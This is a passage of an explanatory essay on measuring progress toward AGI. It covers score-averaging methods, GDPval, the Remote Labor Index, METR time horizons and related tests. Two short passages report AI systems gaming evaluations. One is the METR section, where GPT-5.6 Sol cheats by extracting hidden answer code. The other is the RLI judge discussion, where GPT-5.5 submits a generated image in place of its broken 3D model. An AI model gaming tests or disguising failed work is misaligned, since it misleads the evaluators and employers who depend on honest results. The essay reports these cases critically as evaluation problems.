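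Fourati started from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%, and replaced zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formulas would work. Without the substitution, the geometric mean he reports for GPT-5 would be zero instead of 16%. The substitution affects his overall measure less, which would be about 22% with a true zero.

The choice of range has a larger effect. When one score is zero, M(p) is zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half the range. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but less than 40% on Fourati's measure. Such a low score would be fair if lacking the tenth ability severely impaired the other nine. Fourati argues that abilities do depend on one another, and cites evidence that limits on people's working memory hold back their reasoning. But this assumes that machines have the same dependencies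 as people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without being able to store any new long-term memories, so machines can have at least some abilities without others.

Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, while the arithmetic mean gives 58%. He supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer to GPT-5's scores of about 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the puzzle scores measure something different and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

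He also applies geometric means within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. The drop comes from a zero on the card-sorting test, which a system passes with 14 errors but scores zero on with 15. Under a geometric mean, narrowly failing one test can therefore greatly lower the score for the whole ability.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to weighting cognitive abilities equally. Reynolds thinks of intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for a group of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The standard example is a biological species, whose members share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction, even though individuals vary and the boundaries are fuzzy. Similarly, a person whose working memory suffers under stress may compensate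 by paying closer attention or relying on what they already know.

On this view, the abilities that do most to hold the cluster together should count for more. Reynolds calculates the weight of each ability as

weight = λ × (link to general intelligence in people) + (1 − λ) × (importance to other abilities)

He scales both terms so that the weights add up to 100%. The first term comes from factor analysis and the second is a judgement about which abilities depend on which. He would vary λ between 0.6 and 0.9 and report the resulting range of totals. His sample weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing together, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing and retrieving long-term memories, and 6% for speed.

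These weights give GPT-5 a total of about 64%, higher than its score with equal weights. Reynolds's main complaint about equal weighting is that a system with no durable memory can still score well, but his own sample weights reduce the penalty for that failure from 10 points to 7. The sample weights rely heavily on how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom can form new memories, so they may understate how much a complete lack of memory matters.

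| Method | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Reynolds's sample weights | about 64% |
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean | 57% |
| Fourati's average of power means | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |

The same ten test results therefore support anything from "well past halfway" to "nowhere".

### Above the human median in all ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do this. Correlations between the faculties raise that share. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the increase, but it uses an assumed correlation, not test data.

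Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the average for human tests. One can then treat each score as the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten faculties, and a specific part, which differs for each. Both parts vary equally and have an average of zero.

A person is above the median in all ten faculties exactly when the negative of the general part is smaller than all ten specific parts. These 11 values are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The probability that a person is above the median in all ten is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%.

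About ten out of eleven people in the comparison group would therefore fail. More would pass if the faculties were more closely correlated, but the proportion could reach half only if the correlation were perfect. A system that falls below the median in one or two faculties may have an ordinary human profile, and calling it "below human level" for that reason would mean that most people are too.

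The rule is also less demanding than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately. But if a system is exactly at the median in everything, the same calculation in reverse shows that 10 people in 11 would beat it in at least one faculty. Under the same assumptions, the system would have to reach about the 86th percentile in all ten faculties to match half the sample in every faculty at once.

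"Human-level" could thus mean having a profile of abilities that is common among people, reaching the median in every faculty, or matching a typical person at whatever that person does best. These standards differ greatly, so calling a system human-level means little without specifying which one it met.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "capability contortions", such as using a long context window in place of lasting memory, can earn a system credit for an ability it lacks. To detect them, Reynolds suggests testing a system with its usual aids, such as document search, then with damaged or weaker versions of them, and finally without them. In one of his invented examples, a system's score for retrieving information falls from 80% to 45% and then to 20%. The aid is a contortion because most of the score depended on it. A second system's score falls from 80% to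 70% and then to 65%. Reynolds calls this system's aid compensatory because it extends an ability the system already has.

He combines this idea with a stability index made up of three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability compares a system's ten scores before and after a change in conditions, such as a delay or the loss of a tool. It depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect result. Reynolds therefore wants testers to report the change in the average score as well.
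- Durable learning measures how much newly taught material the system retains in fresh sessions after one day, three days and a week. If it answered 80% of the questions correctly at first and 60% at every later test, it would score 0.75.
- Error decay measures how well the system corrects itself over about five attempts. If its error rate fell steadily from 80% to 20%, it would score 0.75.

The overall index is the geometric mean of the three scores. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get about 0.54, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.67. Reynolds tested no AI systems, and he describes his thresholds as illustrative. His central prediction is that, of two systems with the same total, the more stable one will do better in real use over the following six months. He accepts that the index adds nothing of value if this prediction fails.

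Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system by what it accomplishes, which implies a different answer to the worry about contortions. They argue that the parts of a modern AI system are increasingly hard to separate, and that the human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions. On this view, it does not matter whether a system stores what it remembers in its weights or in a file.

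This is a reasonable reply if the test covers conditions where the workaround might fail. An hour-long test cannot distinguish a long context window from durable memory, but one that spreads the information over months of work might. If long contexts are too expensive or run out, as critics object, the system should fail at some tasks, and testers can check whether it does without deciding which kinds of memory are genuine.

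Examiners usually restrict the tools that people may use in order to isolate one ability. To do the same with an AI system, they first have to decide which parts count as tools. A language model cannot work without a context window, for example, so taking most of it away is more like preventing a student from reading the whole question than like confiscating the student's notes. Removing a part does show how much the system depends on it, which is useful to know if that part could break.

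### Can a cognitive profile predict performance at work?

If cognitive profiles measure real abilities, they should help predict which jobs a system can do. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published a method for matching the profiles of AI systems to the demands of work.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities and about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how much of each ability every question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two models' ratings did not match well enough for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that required one ability often required several others. A statistical model then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

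They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Flash itself. All six profiles were similar. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning, in reasoning about how to use objects, and in object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight.

Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six broad areas, from warehousing to programming, to find out which abilities different jobs require. Each employee chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18. For each activity, the employee then designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points for almost every activity.

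Prunty and colleagues combined the two sets of results into a suitability score for each system and activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the other four varied slightly, mainly for social activities such as building rapport. Changing the type of mean also had little effect on the rankings, even though it greatly changes GPT-5's total. An average can therefore rank systems well even if it is a poor measure of how close they are to AGI.

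A detailed profile therefore added little to a simple ranking for choosing among these six systems. This might be because most jobs need the same abilities. It could also reflect the method, since employees may find it hard to notice the abilities they use automatically. Few of them chose object permanence, for example, although a warehouse worker could not do the job without it.

The study does not show that the profiles predict performance at work. Its suitability scores compare how well systems fit an activity but do not estimate their chance of success, and Prunty and colleagues did not compare the scores with the results of any work. They checked their statistical model on 20 simulated systems, and it recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92 with the true values). But they had generated the simulated answers with the same model, so this check cannot show that the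 model describes real systems accurately.

Prunty and colleagues also tested models without the tools that companies usually add. Software that tracks objects, for example, could make up for a model's poor object permanence. A machine may also do a job differently from a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and learned procedures, whereas a language model may write the same code by recognising familiar patterns. A profile based on human requirements could then mark the model as unsuitable for work it does well. Prunty and colleagues conclude that only results from deployed systems can show where this happens.

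## How can "most economically valuable work" be turned into a test?

Work tests have a system do actual jobs instead of measuring its cognitive abilities separately. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed one in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". To pass his employment test, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than raising the fraction with a special program for each job.

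OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than Nilsson's, because a system has to do the work better than people. It also adds a threshold, "most". The charter does not include a list of tasks or a way to grade them, so a tester has to make several choices before applying the definition.

### Choices a tester has to make

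"Most" presumably means more than half, but testers can count work in several ways. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 10 hours a week on 60 invoices and 30 hours on three audits. A system that can handle only the invoices does 95% of the bookkeeper's tasks but 25% of the hours. Counting wages gives an hour of a surgeon's work more weight than an hour of a cleaner's. If the tester counts whole jobs, as Nilsson did, the system scores zero because it cannot do the bookkeeper's whole job.

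With "most", a system could meet the criterion even if it were useless in every hospital and school. Replacing "most" with "any" would make the criterion much harder to meet, since a single job the system could not do would disqualify it.

The value of work also depends on what machines can do. If software made bookkeeping almost free, people would earn little from it, and it would make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. If testers updated their list of valuable work every year, they could keep removing tasks that AI systems had learned to do, and the systems might never be able to do "most" of the list. Fixing the list at a certain date avoids this.

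A test of whether a system can "outperform humans" needs to specify which humans. Few members of the public can draft a contract, so drafting contracts better than the public is weak evidence of a system's ability. Practising lawyers are harder to outperform, and the best lawyers are harder still.

Testers also have to decide whether to include physical work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, left it out when he assessed an Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). He defined AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. Even by this limited definition, he rated the model only "almost" AGI.

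The last choice is how much supervision to allow. A person who writes a detailed brief, checks the result and sends it back for corrections has done part of the work. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" excludes some of this help but does not set a limit.

### How GDPval works

GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and looked in each for the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had the model GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, after weighting tasks by relevance, importance and frequency.

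This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full test has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Wages therefore determine which occupations are included, but all included occupations count equally, regardless of size.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Reviewers checked each task about five times on average. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the launch results come from this open set. The median task in this set took a professional 5 hours, and the longest took 100.

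Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables, which took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a tie 10% of the time, for example, it would score 55%.

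The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other does not.

GDPval includes only work that a person can hand over in a complete written request. It leaves out manual labour, conversations with colleagues or clients, and tasks that depend on proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on requests cut to an average of 42% of their original length. It did worse when it had to work out for itself where to find the data and how to approach the problem.

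### GDPval results

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in just over half the tasks, which does not fit that figure. The win rates in this table show that OpenAI's models had improved steadily. The last two columns show the speedup compared with a professional working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Speed if nobody checks the work | Speed with checking and repair |
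|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The last column assumes that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed less than 5 minutes. The expected total time with GPT-5 is about 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which saves only 11% of the professional's time. A model has to win about 28% of the time for trying it first to save any time, so using GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. The same model could therefore score very differently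 on a test that gives full credit for unsupervised work and on one that subtracts the time spent supervising it.

Work that lost a comparison was sometimes still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all.

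These results describe models from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published results from its own adaptation of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra scored higher than Sol on a test of business workflows, 69% to 60%, so it was not simply a weaker model. It took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, and may have stopped before its work was good enough.

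### How file formats affect the scores

Of the two best models at launch, GPT-5 did better when the deliverable was plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better for every other file type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders tended to prefer Claude for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy.

Some of GPT-5's losses had little to do with its knowledge of the occupation. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. It then inspected its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the PowerPoint error rate fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

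A score for one file type does not isolate the effect of the format, because different occupations use different formats. The models also had different tools: Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, while the OpenAI models had web search and a code interpreter. The results therefore compare models together with their tools, and a better file-creation tool could change the ranking.

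### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI system can complete a freelance project from start to finish. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding a few projects from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

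Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the deliverable that a professional produced. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a stone of a different shape, and the system must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. In another, the system must use a recorded voiceover to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Mazeika and colleagues published 10 projects and kept the other 230 private to reduce contamination.

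The Remote Labor Index (RLI) excludes physical work, teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects. Leaving those projects out makes the test more informative about remaining weaknesses but lowers the score, so a system's success rate across all freelance work on Upwork could be higher than its RLI score.

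The automation rate is the share of projects an AI completes to a standard a client would accept. For each project, three evaluators independently read the brief, look at the professional's deliverable and then inspect the AI's files. Each judges whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues then checked every apparent success themselves. The AI gets no credit for beating other AI systems or for coming close.

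The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but agreement was easier because almost all the AI work at launch failed. If each evaluator had passed a random 3% of the projects, any two would still have agreed about 94% of the time. Better evidence comes from a check of 50 random projects, in which two of the paper's co-authors found no case where evaluators had wrongly rejected the AI's work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

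### The rise in the automation rate

The best system at launch in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One system delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next.

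Manus's result also depends on the unit of measurement. It completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total, but they were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 (*Import AI 464*, 2026). That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 projects.

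The record more than doubled again in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the next day the model led the ranking with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
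| before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 would be about 6 points either way, so its lead over the other systems is too large to be explained by chance in which projects were chosen.

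The Center for AI Safety estimates that the score doubles every three months. This fits the record so far, since 2.5% doubled four times is 40%. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the trend has to end soon, because the score cannot exceed 100%. Two more doublings from 41.3% would pass that limit.

Part of the rise came from changes in how the systems were tested. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues allowed up to $30 of computation per project, and their computer-use agent had one hour by default. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run. The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a separate AI agent that examines the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. These changes were meant to show the models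 at their best, which is reasonable for a test of capability, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the gain from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models alone.

The Center tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the test much cheaper. It set the judge's threshold so that the average score for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' average of about 3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the systems in roughly the right order. One likely reason for the inflated scores is that judging requires opening files in professional software and inspecting them, which the systems under test also do poorly. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the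 model. An evaluator has to open the model to notice this.

### Why the same models did well on GDPval and badly on the RLI

GDPval and the RLI came out within weeks of each other, with very different results for similar models. GPT-5 took both tests.

| | GDPval, open set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical work | reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
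| Question for the grader | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept the AI's work? |
| Average time per judgement | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

RLI projects take people longer, but this may not explain the gap. On GDPval, models won most often on tasks of less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks became longer. In the July RLI results, however, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with the time a person had needed. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. Task length may affect success within one kind of work, such as coding, and still be a poor guide to it across many kinds.

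The type of work is a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, and language models are relatively good at those. The researchers deliberately gave the RLI less of this work and more design, engineering and audiovisual production. Its projects also involve more files and file types than GDPval's. The few successes at launch were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts. Many of the failures occurred because the systems couldn't check complicated visual or interactive work, such as a building plan or a game. GPT-5's broken PDFs on GDPval had a similar cause, but a system can correct a slide after looking at one image, while it has to check a 3D model of a house from every side.

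The difference in grading is harder to assess because each test is stricter in some respects. GDPval is stricter with a usable but slightly inferior report, which loses the comparison. The same report might pass on the RLI if a client would still accept it, since evaluators are told to tolerate small flaws like those in the professional's own work.

Relative grading also lets weak work win by accident. Suppose that graders never call a tie and all mistakenly pick the worse piece of work at the same rate. Agreement of 71% would then imply an error rate of about 18%, so a model whose work was always worse than the professional's would still win that share of its comparisons. The RLI removes most accidental wins by using the majority decision of three evaluators and auditing every success. Grading errors could account for some of GPT-5's 39.0%, but probably not most of the 37-point gap.

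By November 2026 the best RLI score, 41.3%, was not far below the best score at GDPval's launch, 47.6%, but the two scores mean different things. A model that scored 50% on GDPval would be near the level of professionals on that set of tasks, while a client using a model that scored 50% on the RLI would have to find someone else for half the projects.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a newer work test with tasks from 13 groups of industries. It reports both a pass rate and a mean score, which evidently includes credit for partly finished work. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate, 24.0%, with a mean score of 42.8%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most systems passed no tasks at the hardest of the three levels.

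OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which should not be compared with the June pass rates. A later table in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, covering 122 public tasks, gives Astra a pass rate of 42.6% and a mean score of 73.1%. OpenAI's figure falls between the two. It cannot be the pass rate from a single run of the 122 tasks, because 72 passes would be 59.0% and 73 would be 59.8%. OpenAI may have used different tasks, a different harness or a different scoring method. The best pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon in Snorkel AI's later table, though the June tasks may not have been the same.

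The two measures can also rank systems differently. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more tasks than Astra (43.4% against 42.6%) but had a lower mean score (71.6% against 73.1%). An employer who can finish incomplete work might choose Astra. Someone who wants to delegate a task completely would look at the pass rate, which is also closer to the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition.

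Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar gap when they tested AI systems on their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but its staff know what they would accept from a colleague.

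### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

Once a work test is public, developers can train for it. To avoid this, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test at the start of 2026. A judge designs several days of work without disclosing it in advance. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

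Ng's test could include much of what GDPval and the RLI leave out, such as learning on the job, talking to customers and finding out what the client wants, though it would still leave out physical work. It would also be hard to prepare for, since developers could not know whether the judge would choose customer service or music transcription.

The judge's freedom makes the results harder to compare. A judge who knows the weaknesses of current systems could pick a job that nearly all of them would fail, while another might choose one that they do well. Drawing jobs at random from employment statistics would be fairer, but a test of "most" work would then need many trials. In ten random trials, a system that can do only 40% of remote jobs would still pass six or more about one time in six. A system that can do 60% of the jobs would pass five or fewer more than a third of the time. With 100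 trials, the weaker system would pass more than half less than 2% of the time, but the judges would have to design and supervise several days of work for each trial.

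## Would passing a work test show general intelligence?

If an AI system passed a work test, people might conclude that it has general ability, that it can work without supervision or that it will soon change the economy. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. A system could be good at many kinds of work but need constant checking, and a simple machine can transform an industry without having general ability.

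### Earnings and breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues do not define AGI by economic value, because narrow technologies can also be worth billions. Their example is the iPhone, which is extremely profitable but not generally intelligent. The same objection applies to defining AGI by the amount of work a machine can do. In 1800 most of the world's workers farmed, and tractors and combine harvesters can now do much of what they did. These machines could therefore do a large part of the economically valuable work of 1800 without being generally intelligent.

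Defenders of work tests can reply that these tests measure breadth as well as value. A phone can bring in billions by doing the same few things for many customers, but it cannot draft a contract, audit a company's accounts and edit a film. A single system that did professional work in all 44 of GDPval's occupations would need many skills. It is much harder for a narrow system to show that breadth than to generate high revenue.

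A work test is harder to pass without general intelligence when its occupations differ more from one another. Lawyers, accountants and managers spend much of their time at a computer reading documents and writing reports, so success in all three jobs may depend on one set of skills. A developer could also train a system separately for each occupation. That system would be useful in many jobs but might fail at one it wasn't trained for. Success in occupations the developer did not prepare for is better evidence of general ability.

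The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines make some of them cheap. A pocket calculator would have outperformed the people observatories and companies once paid to do arithmetic by hand, but arithmetic alone now earns almost nothing. If testers updated their list of valuable work, a system's score could fall even if the system stayed the same.

Failing a work test is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Few people can practise more than one or two professions, so almost everyone would fail a test that required expert work in most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their definition of AGI requires only the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, so an AGI could exist long before Replacement AI.

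### From tasks to jobs

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score separate tasks or projects. A job combines many tasks, and a mistake in one can ruin the next. If a piece of work has n steps, all of them must succeed and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(whole succeeds) = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
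| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A small improvement on a test of single steps, from 95% to 99% accuracy, turns a system that usually fails at 20-step work into one that usually succeeds.

Real work rarely fits this formula exactly. Workers notice and correct some of their mistakes. An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong but corrects four out of five errors is as reliable as one that gets 1% wrong and corrects none, so it would complete a 20-step job 82% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads the instructions may get every later step wrong. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of jobs, the other 95% would succeed. Testers can therefore predict little about whole jobs from the success rate for single steps unless they also know how errors cluster and how often the agent corrects them.

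A job also includes work that nobody assigns, such as noticing a problem, deciding what to do first or telling a client that the plan won't work. Tests that supply complete instructions leave much of this out.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon refers to how long the task would take a person.

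METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and AI research tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fitted a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

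METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. This is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives the 80% horizon as about 4 hours.

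If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, these figures would give k = 1. The model's 95% horizon would then be about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon about 10 minutes. Such high success rates are hard to estimate from eight attempts per task, so these two figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Still, the same model can seem able to do two days of work or ten minutes of it, depending on the success rate required. Someone who can check the result and try again might care most about the 50% horizon, while someone who cannot check needs a much higher success rate.

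In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values were within the old margins of error.

METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, testers estimate its horizon by extending the curve beyond the data.

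METR's newer measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

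The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The method works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

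Models can also score well without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Finding such a flaw takes skill, but an employer who wanted the work done would not count it as a success.

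The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) objects to treating METR's chart as a sign that AGI is close, as some people have, because the chart covered only programming and AI research and did not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Even within programming, the chart may favour tidy tasks. METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than a test. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, so the figure does not describe current systems.

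### AI agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for AI agents on its researchers' work, which is much messier than benchmark tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the November figures.

| Time a person would need | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in the November report |
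|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
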